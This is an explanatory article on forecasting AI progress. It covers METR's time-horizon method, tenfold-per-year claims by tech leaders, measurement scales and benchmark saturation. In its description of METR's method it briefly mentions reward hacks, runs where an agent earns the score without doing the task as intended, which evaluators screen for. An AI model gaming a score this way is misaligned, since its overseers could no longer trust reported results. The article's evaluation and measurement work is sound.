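# Extrapolating AI capability growth: why yearly improvement rates are hard to forecast and when they mislead

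## Growth rates and the measures of AI progress

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often extrapolate a growth rate. A forecaster picks a quantity that describes AI systems, such as the computing power used to train them or the difficulty of the tasks they can do, calculates the factor by which it multiplies each year, and assumes that factor will hold. The method is appealing because some of these quantities have grown at a fairly steady proportional rate for years. But the forecast depends heavily on which quantity and which years the forecaster picks, and next year's rate may differ from last year's.

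### Growth factors, doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity's growth factor is the number it is multiplied by in one year, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. When growth is exponential, meaning that the proportional rate stays constant, either can be calculated from the other. A quantity that doubles every d months doubles 12/d times a year, so its yearly growth factor is 2^(12/d).

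Doubling times of 7, 4 and 3.6 months often come up in discussions of AI. A doubling time of 7 months gives 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings a year, which is a yearly growth factor of 2^1.7, or about 3.3. A doubling time of 4 months gives three doublings a year and a factor of 8, and 3.6 months gives three and a third doublings and a factor of about 10. Conversely, the doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For a factor of 10, that logarithm is about 3.32, and 12/3.32 is about 3.6 months.

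A small change in the doubling time can greatly change the yearly growth factor. Halving the doubling time doubles the number of doublings in a year, which squares the growth factor, so 3.3 times a year becomes almost 11. Shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6, a difference of twelve days, raises the yearly factor from 8 to 10. Two people with similar estimates of the doubling time may therefore expect rather different amounts of growth over the next year.

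Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. If a quantity starts at Q₀ and doubles every d months, its value after t months is Q₀ × 2^(t/d), and the base-2 logarithm of that value is log₂ Q₀ + t/d. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, with slope 1/d. The line bends upward if the proportional growth rate rises and flattens if it falls.

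A measure can be badly wrong about how capable any one model is and still give the right rate of improvement, but only if it is off by the same factor for old and new models. For example, if every measurement in a series is ten times too large, the whole line on a logarithmic scale is one power of ten too high, but its slope and the doubling time stay the same.

### What people extrapolate

The quantities that forecasters most often project forward differ in kind, and a growth factor for one says little by itself about another.

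| Quantity | What it counts | Input or result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations carried out in training a model | Input |
| Algorithmic efficiency | How much less training compute newer methods need for the same performance | Input |
| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency | Input |
| Price for a fixed performance | What a user pays for a set level of performance | Result |
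| Benchmark score | Share of a test's questions or tasks that a model gets right | Result |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed with a stated probability | Result |

Training compute comes closest to a physical count. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, which found that the compute used in AI training doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. By the conversion above, that is a factor of 11.5 a year. This figure measures what developers put into training, so it doesn't show that AI became 11.5 times better each year.

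Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. If a new training method reaches an old model's score with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled on that test, but a different test might give a different number. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth factors multiply too. For illustration, if training compute doubles every 6 months (a factor of 4 a year) and efficiency doubles every 12 (a factor of 2), effective compute grows by a factor of 8 a year and doubles every 4 months.

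Price falls as AI improves, so the natural measure is a halving time, and a "tenfold improvement" means that the same performance costs a tenth as much as it did a year earlier. A falling price means that existing abilities are getting cheaper, but the best models may not be able to do anything new. Price also depends on competition and the seller's margins, which are not necessarily linked to the technology.

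A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, usually scored as a percentage. A percentage score cannot keep growing by a constant factor because it cannot exceed 100%. If a model doubles the previous score from 45% to 90%, no later model can double it again. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around this ceiling by combining many tests of different difficulty on a single scale. The time horizon instead expresses ability in hours and minutes of human work, which have no upper limit in principle.

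The distinction between inputs and results matters because results don't improve at a fixed rate as inputs grow. Tenfold growth in compute might raise a model's score by a few points on one test and take it from failure to near-perfection on another. Forecasting AI capabilities from the growth of an input therefore also requires an assumption about how capabilities respond to that input, and this assumption can be wrong even if the input grows as projected.

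### How METR measures a time horizon

People now extrapolate the time horizon more than any other result in the table. Kwa and colleagues introduced it at METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Tying a statistical score of ability to an outside unit is an older idea, which the Lexile scale applies to reading.

The measurement starts from a collection of automatically scored tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues used 170. Sixty-six are single steps from a developer's day that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from a suite called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems from a suite called RE-Bench. In the middle of the range, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular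 simulation takes an expert 9 minutes, and writing a script that infers how to convert one data format into another takes 56 minutes.

METR then times people doing the tasks. In the original study, skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is an average taken on the logarithmic scale. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, while an ordinary average would give two and a half.

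Some task lengths are estimates rather than measured times. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 of the original tasks themselves. In METR's later suite of 228 tasks, 29% of the lengths are expert estimates, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Measured times are especially scarce for the longest tasks, which matter most for recent models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

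Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks. Each agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a problem in many steps. In the original study, each agent attempted each task about eight times. Where a task gives a graded score, the researchers convert it to success or failure using a threshold set at human performance. They also look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent gets the score without doing the task as intended.

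For each model, METR now has a list of task lengths and a record of success and failure at each. It fits a logistic curve to them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8 on the same curve, and it is always shorter than h.

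Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes; with a ratio of five, its 80% horizon would be 22 minutes. On the same curve, it would still have nearly a one-in-four chance of completing tasks of more than seven hours. The chance of success therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the 50% horizon, which is a convenient reference point. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

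METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or between eleven and twelve doublings in a little over six years. The line fitted to all the frontier models (those among the most capable when they came out) gives a doubling time of 207 days. Raising the required success rate to 80% makes the horizons much shorter but barely changes the doubling time, which becomes 204 days.

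Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method does not build in the exponential trend, because it uses release dates only to plot the horizons, not to estimate them. They do not dispute the trend, but they object to the curve, which assumes that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. When they estimated the shape from the data instead, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time elsewhere. On this analysis, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This is a weakness in the unit, and it affects how much weight to give a growth factor from the earlier years.

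Errors in the human times worry me-too readers of the chart less than one might expect, at least for the slope.

Errors in measuring how long people take on tasks change the time horizons far more than they change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to include uncertainty in human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variant.

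### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human expert. Readers often mistake it for how long the model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a piece of code in one go.

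An AI agent with a two-hour time horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon therefore partly reflects differences between tasks that human completion time does not capture.

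A task's length also has to come from a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR means something closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

METR says that a model's time horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs it can do, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model could do anyone's working day. The people METR times start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and someone who knows the project would often finish much sooner. The tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they cover a narrow range of occupations. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls the restriction to software and research an important limitation, because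 AI abilities vary so much between types of task.

### The published doubling times

METR announced the trend in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The doubling time was about 7 months for models released since 2019, which is the 3.3-fold yearly growth in the first example above. Kwa and colleagues already noted that o3 lay above the long-run line and that the trend might have sped up since 2024, though they had data on only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025.

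In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as on the old suite. The early models were no longer practical to test, so METR kept their old estimates. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old suite, and for models since 2024 it was 89 days, compared with 109.

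| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 |
| METR, November 2026 | Old and new task suites | About 3.6 months | 10 |

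The January figures came from one organisation on one day. They give a yearly growth factor of 3.6, 6.9 or 17, depending on the trend line's starting date, so a doubling time quoted without that date is close to useless. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put recent growth at about ten times a year.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones made the trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thought it likely that the added tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that the new suite measured a slightly different trend.

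METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March 2026, so the January numbers are no longer its latest estimates for those models. By then the leading models were nearing the limit of what its task suite could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours but did not take the specific number literally. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

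The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 November. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. Across the old and new suites, the doubling time is about 3.6 months, so the time horizon is one measure whose recent growth can fairly be described as "ten times a year". Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but it was seven. Four months was METR's more tentative estimate for the models of 2024.

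## What a claim of tenfold yearly improvement measures

When people say that AI improves tenfold each year, some mean METR's time horizon, some mean the price of a given level of performance, some mean effective compute, and others don't specify a quantity.

### Musk's tenfold

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has made the claim repeatedly. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI seemed to be "growing in capability by perhaps five or tenfold per year" (Fortune, 2023). At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he said AI would get ten times better that year (Fortune, 2024).

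Musk gave his reasoning on the podcast *Moonshots* in January 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted a tidied version, and The Singju Post (2026) published a full transcript. He said that better algorithms could raise "intelligence density", the amount of intelligence an AI has per gigabyte of file size, by about a hundredfold on the same computer. He added that computers were improving too, and Dave Blundin, a co-host, said that budgets were also growing. Musk concluded that AI was on "a 10x improvement per year type of thing" for the foreseeable future.

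But two orders of magnitude is a total, and Musk gave no date for reaching it. Reaching it in two years would take tenfold growth each year, while reaching it in five would take only about 2.5-fold. He also didn't explain how to measure intelligence, so nobody can calculate how much of it a gigabyte holds. The factors he cited (better algorithms, better computers and bigger budgets) are roughly those that make up effective compute, so the most charitable reading is that he was estimating the growth of an input. He also equated tenfold growth with "a thousand percent", but it is an increase of 900%.

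In August 2026 Musk posted a bar chart with the caption "AI is a supersonic tsunami". The bars ran from July 2023 to July 2026 and grew steeply, but the chart had no vertical axis. Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, traced it to a nearly identical chart from the investor Paul Graham, who had suggested that it showed an unnamed company's revenue. If the bars start at zero on a linear scale, a reader could measure them and calculate a growth factor, but it would be for one company's sales.

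### Altman's price and Suleyman's compute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more specific claim in his essay *Three Observations*, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on 9 February 2025. Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Because he held the level fixed, this is a claim about price. He compared it with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months, or a factor of about 1.6 a year.

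Altman's example implies a faster rate than his tenfold a year. He wrote that the price per token (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Even if that took 18 months, the yearly factor is 150^(12/18), or about 28. The example also compares two different models, so it holds the level of AI fixed only if they perform equally well. Price per token also leaves out how many tokens each model needs to finish a job.

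In the same essay, Altman also wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the economic and social value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". By these rules, if resources grow tenfold every year, intelligence rises by the same fixed amount each year, while its value grows faster than exponentially. A reader could therefore conclude from the essay that AI improves steadily, exponentially or faster than exponentially, depending on which quantity "improves" refers to.

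Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in April 2026 that effective compute would rise another 1,000-fold by the end of 2028. That is tenfold a year if counted from the end of 2025, or about 13-fold a year if counted from the month he wrote it. Under Altman's logarithmic rule, a 1,000-fold rise in resources would raise intelligence by three equal steps, one for each factor of ten.

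### The arithmetic behind tenfold time horizons

In a January note on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original study, estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the study (METR, 2026). That is a yearly factor of 6^(12/9), or about 10.9, and a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

The LessWrong post that put growth at ten times a year derived the figure differently, from two trends with doubling times of about 3 and 4 months. It settled on 3.5 months, which gives a yearly factor of 2^(12/3.5), or 10.8. The two trends alone give factors of 16 and 8, so in January 2026 ten was a reasonable middle value in a wide range. METR's later estimate, in November, was a doubling time of 3.6 months, which gives a factor of about 10.1.

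Kwa still believes the study's core results, but he wrote in the same note that many people "overstate the precision of our time horizon measurements" and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

### Ratio, interval and ordinal scales

"Ten times" describes a ratio, and ratios only make sense for some kinds of numbers. Length is one of these, so it is said to be on a ratio scale. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank whether both are measured in metres or feet, because zero means no length in either unit.

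Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale. Its steps are equal, but its zero, the freezing point of water, is a convention. A rise from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68 degrees, or 36%. Differences can still be compared, since a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice as large as one from 10°C to 20°C in both units. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful, and they show that 20°C is only about 3.5% hotter than 10°C.

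An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it ranks. From the finishing places in a race, we know that the winner beat the runner-up, but not whether the gap was a second or an hour.

The types of scale differ in which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. On a ratio scale, we can multiply every value by a positive constant a, so x becomes ax. On an interval scale, we can also add a constant, so x becomes ax + b. On an ordinal scale, we can apply any function that preserves the order. A growth factor is one value divided by another, x₂/x₁. Multiplying both values by a leaves it unchanged, but adding b to both changes it, so growth factors are meaningful only on a ratio scale.

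The type of scale also limits what we can say about the shape of growth. If a measure only ranks AI systems, we cannot use its chart to determine whether progress is exponential, because taking logarithms of the scores would preserve the ranking but turn an exponential curve into a straight line.

Price and training compute are both on ratio scales, so "ten times cheaper" and "ten times more compute" are clear. Altman's "intelligence" is instead a logarithm of compute. If a model uses 10²⁴ operations, the base-10 logarithm is 24, so a model twice as intelligent would have a logarithm of 48 and need 10⁴⁸ operations. If we instead count in units of 10²⁰ operations, the first model uses 10⁴ units and its logarithm is 4, so a model twice as intelligent needs 10⁸ units, or 10²⁸ operations. The compute needed to double intelligence shouldn't depend on how we count operations, so "twice as intelligent"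 has no meaning on this scale.

### Whether capability has a unit

AI capability has no agreed unit. Suppose one model answers 90% of a test's questions correctly and its successor answers 99%. The successor gets 1.1 times as many right, makes a tenth as many errors, and has 11 times the odds of a correct answer (99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1). All three ratios are correct, but there is no more reason to treat one than another as the ratio of the two models' capabilities. A different mix of easy and hard questions would also change all three.

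Combining many tests gives a broader measure but not a scale with a true zero. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 on its index and later at 150, because it had changed the scale. The gaps between models' scores may be informative, although they depend on an assumed curve linking ability to test scores. The ratio of two models' scores would change with the next rescaling.

The best reply to this argument is the time horizon. Zero minutes is a true zero, and a minute means the same thing to everyone, so a two-hour horizon is four times a 30-minute one. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a "common currency" for very different tasks and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. Ord also notes that human time cannot explain every improvement, because people can quickly do some spatial reasoning that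 AI systems can't, and AI systems can quickly do some things that would take people an extremely long time.

The reply works for the time horizon itself. "The time horizon grew tenfold" has a definite meaning if the speaker specifies the tasks and the people who were timed, because a horizon is always relative to both, as Kwa and colleagues stress. But tenfold growth in the horizon doesn't imply that the AI became ten times more capable.

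METR's own formula gives one reason for doubt. Rearranged, it sets the logarithm of the odds of success equal to β(log h − log t), where h is the horizon and t is the task's length. Because the horizon enters only through its logarithm, making h ten times longer with β unchanged adds the same amount to the log-odds on every task. In the raw scores, too, each doubling of the horizon goes with roughly six more percentage points of METR's tasks solved, so a tenfold gain corresponds to about 20 points.

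Treating minutes as units of capability also leads to odd conclusions. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability, that single upgrade would have added 426 minutes, more than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. The estimates are uncertain at that length, but any quantity that more than doubles in one step increases by more than its previous total.

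The time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. A problem slightly beyond someone's training can take them weeks instead of an hour. If time does rise this way, each tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty, and AI with an exponentially growing time horizon is improving at a steady rate. Someone interested in AI's economic value could fairly object that employers pay for labour by the hour, so hours are the right measure. The data can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the same measurements and differ over what "capability" should mean.

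### Equal ratios, unequal progress

Even people who prefer to count in hours need to know whether a tenfold gain represents the same amount of progress wherever it occurs. Nguyen and Fithian call this property comparability and tested it on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

Their main statistical model gives each AI an ability, α, and each task a difficulty, θ, and sets the log-odds of success at α − βθ. A flexible curve, f, relates a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time a person takes to complete it. An AI's time horizon is the human completion time at which the expected difficulty gives the AI a 50% chance of success. METR's method amounts to assuming f is a straight line.

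The steeper f is, the more an AI's ability must improve to extend its horizon. f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability is enough for the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30. An AI with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed at tasks of any given length.

The evidence for the flat stretch is fairly good. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their models to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth. Their curved models did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, and the straight-line version did better than METR's original method on 11. Much of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the difference was too uncertain to separate from zero, so the evidence depends on the pooled results.

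This matters most for growth factors that cover the GPT-4 era. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, inside the flat stretch, so its immediate successors could multiply their horizons with modest gains in ability. Current models have horizons of many hours, where f is close to straight up to about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond that, and that checks on a straight-line model wouldn't detect the change. A future tenfold gain from 30 hours to 300 may be easier or harder than the last one.

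Nguyen and Fithian also suggest plotting α itself, which they call Rasch ability after a standard model in educational testing. Like Celsius, it is an interval scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, so "ten times the ability" has no meaning. When they chose the zero and unit that best matched METR's chart, the abilities almost coincided with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and the match was visibly closer than that of their own corrected time horizons. They conclude that METR's method may inadvertently be estimating ability rather than time. If so, a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart represents equal steps in ability, and the factor of ten appears only when someone converts those steps into minutes.

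### From task length to "5,000 times more capable"

A growth factor for task length is easily mistaken for one for capability, as in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developing advanced AI in an economy built around growth increases its risks. The paper cites METR's trend, in which the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success doubles about every 7 months, and correctly converts this to more than threefold growth a year. It then states that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year" and projects that by 2030 AI will exceed GPT-4's capability about 5,000-fold and GPT-5's about 200-fold.

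The multiplication is correct, since a factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which at 7 months each take a little over seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023. But the quantity that doubles is the length of software task that AI completes with 80% success, and it is a mistake to call that "capability".

The forecast is much easier to picture when stated as a task length. GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes, and 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, so its 80% horizon was roughly 40 to 60 seconds. Five thousand times that is 56 to 83 hours, or about one and a half to two working weeks. AI that could do software tasks of that length with 80% success would be very useful, and anyone with suitable tasks could check whether it existed. This task length forecast may even be too low, because horizons have grown faster than the 7-month trend since 2024.

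Other numbers in the same paper give very different ratios. O'Neill and colleagues cite a framework that scores AI across ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, a ratio of 2.1, whereas their extrapolation implies a ratio of 25. They also report that the smallest model able to solve a difficult technical challenge halves in size every 3 months. If capability were measured that way, AI would improve 16-fold a year.

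O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Even if it applied to them perfectly, it would still be a trend in task length.

### What a tenfold claim must state

A claim of tenfold improvement needs to name its quantity, the test behind it, the reliability level where success is involved, and the period.

The choice of test affects the measured rate of improvement even when the quantity is price or effective compute. "A given level of AI" could mean a certain score on a mathematics exam or on a set of programming tasks, and the price of reaching one may fall faster than the price of reaching the other. Likewise, the efficiency gain counted in effective compute depends on the level of performance at which old and new methods are compared. A usable test of Musk's intelligence density would fix a score and track the file size of the smallest model that reaches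 it.

Both years' horizons have to be at the same reliability level. Comparing last year's 80% horizon with this year's 50% horizon would inflate the growth four- to sixfold. METR doesn't measure horizons at near-perfect success rates, so a claim of tenfold growth at those rates would have little data to support it.

The speaker should give the period's start and end dates and make clear whether it lies in the past or the future. A complete claim might read: "The 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks grew tenfold a year between the best models of early 2024 and those of late 2026." Someone who doubted it could rerun the tasks or choose other dates. Musk's 2024 claim gave a period, but nobody can now establish whether AI got ten times better that year, because he never specified what to measure.

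## What benchmark saturation does to a trend

A claim about AI progress can mislead even if it specifies the test, reliability level and dates, because a test stops measuring progress once the best models get nearly everything right. Most AI benchmarks reach that point within years or even months of release, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Extrapolating from benchmark scores therefore requires knowing how scores behave near the top and bottom of their range.

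### When a benchmark counts as saturated

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart and near the highest score achievable in practice. They call it stagnated if the scores are close together but well below that maximum. Models bunched at 30%, for example, may improve again once someone finds a better training method. The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human-level performance, because models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

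To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues calculate an index from the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, roughly the gap that chance alone tends to produce between equally good models. If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 when the gap is one standard error and to 0.02 when it is two. Akhtar and colleagues treat an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

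To get the standard error, the researchers calculate s(1 − s)/m for each of the two scores s, add the results and take the square root. In the ordinary formula, m is the number of questions, but they use the square root of that number so that a few very large tests don't look unsaturated merely because of their size.

The choice of m can change how saturated a benchmark is rated. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 88%. With m = 20, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, which is high saturation. With m = 400, the standard error is 2.1 points, R is 1.9 and the index is 0.03, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their ranking hardly changed. The index is therefore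 more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. Five models tied at 30% would get an index of 1.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, which they found through 61 reports by AI developers, widely cited papers and targeted searches. Twenty-three researchers recorded the benchmarks' characteristics, and the analysis covered 14 properties that might affect saturation, such as age, size, language and who wrote the questions. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

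Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference is modest and not statistically significant by itself, but age remained a predictor when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more questions mean a smaller standard error and a lower index. The 43% figure is probably the most important for forecasting, because it means a test may yield less than two years of usable trend.

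Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks that keep their questions private were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four of them, so this is weak evidence. Multiple-choice and open-ended tests also showed no meaningful difference, and that comparison is more informative because it covered 28 of one and 31 of the other at similar ages. Generating questions from templates didn't seem to matter either. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

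In their abstract, Akhtar and colleagues say that expert curation makes benchmarks more resistant to saturation. Expert-curated tests were less saturated at comparable ages, and some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the best models after years of use. But the crowdsourced tests were older on average, and the researchers acknowledge that age may explain part of the difference.

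### Steady progress on an S-curve

Saturation is the last stage of a distortion that affects percentage scores throughout a test's life. Suppose that AI ability, A, starts at 0 and rises by exactly one unit every year, and that scores on some test follow a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(A − 4)))

A model with an ability of 4 gets half the questions right, and the 1.5 determines how steeply the score rises with ability. The formula gives these scores:

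| Year | Score | Gain in percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | | −6.0 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.9 | −4.5 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 3.6 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 18.2% | 13.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 31.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 95.3% | 13.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 98.9% | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 99.8% | 0.9 | 6.0 |

Ability rises at the same pace throughout, but the score doesn't. After two years the best model still gets less than 5%, and an observer could easily conclude that AI can't do this kind of task. Over the next three years the score rises by 77 points, which looks like a breakthrough. It then takes three more years to gain another 18 points, which looks like a slowdown.

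Extrapolating the scores themselves gives wrong answers at almost every stage. In year 3, repeating the last gain would give a forecast of 32% for year 4, and repeating the last growth factor would give 70%. The actual score is 50%. Applying the same growth factor again gives an impossible 270% for year 5. In year 5, repeating the last gain also gives an impossible forecast, 114% for year 6.

Converting scores to log-odds solves this problem. The log-odds of a correct answer are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. For this test they equal 1.5(A − 4), so they rise by 1.5 every year. Someone who calculated log-odds of −3 and −1.5 in years 2 and 3 could extend the line to 0 and 1.5 in years 4 and 5, convert back, and correctly predict scores of 50% and 82%.

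But near the ceiling, a single answer can change the log-odds a lot. On a 200-question test, a model that gets 101 answers right instead of 100 gains 0.02 in log-odds, which is about five days of progress in this example. A model that gets 199 right instead of 198 gains 0.7, or more than five months of progress. If it gets everything right, its log-odds are infinite. The transformation straightens the curve, but it can't recover differences in ability that the test no longer measures.

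Guessing complicates trends at low scores. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. In figures from Epoch AI, Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023, Claude 3 Opus 47% in February 2024 and Grok 4 87% in July 2025. Progress rose from 19 percentage points a year in the first interval to 29 in the second. In log-odds it nearly doubled, from 0.8 a year to 1.5. If we first rescale the scores so that 25% counts as zero, the log-odds rise by 1.6 a year and then 1.8, so progress barely sped up. Three models are far too few to establish a trend, but they show that a reported acceleration can depend on how the analyst treats guessing.

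### Faulty questions and replacement tests

Many benchmarks contain questions with a wrong official answer or a faulty scoring program. Suppose that 4% of the questions in the example are faulty and that every model is marked wrong on them. The scores for years 6, 7 and 8 are then 91.4%, 94.9% and 95.8%. Their log-odds are about 2.4, 2.9 and 3.1, so the yearly gains shrink to 0.6 and 0.2 even though ability keeps rising at the same pace. A forecaster who assumed that 100% was achievable would mistake the effect of the faulty questions for a slowdown in AI.

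In its January note on time horizons, METR describes an extreme case in which such errors would cap scores at 98% and every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Some of these problems lower scores, while others raise them, as when test questions or close variants appear in the training data. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, seems to have both kinds. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks have checks that reject working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant code in training.

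When a test saturates, researchers usually replace it with a harder one. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at first, and they consider a benchmark already dead if those models start at 80%. This is sensible advice for making a benchmark last, but it puts today's models on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where scores are least useful for predicting when the rise will come.

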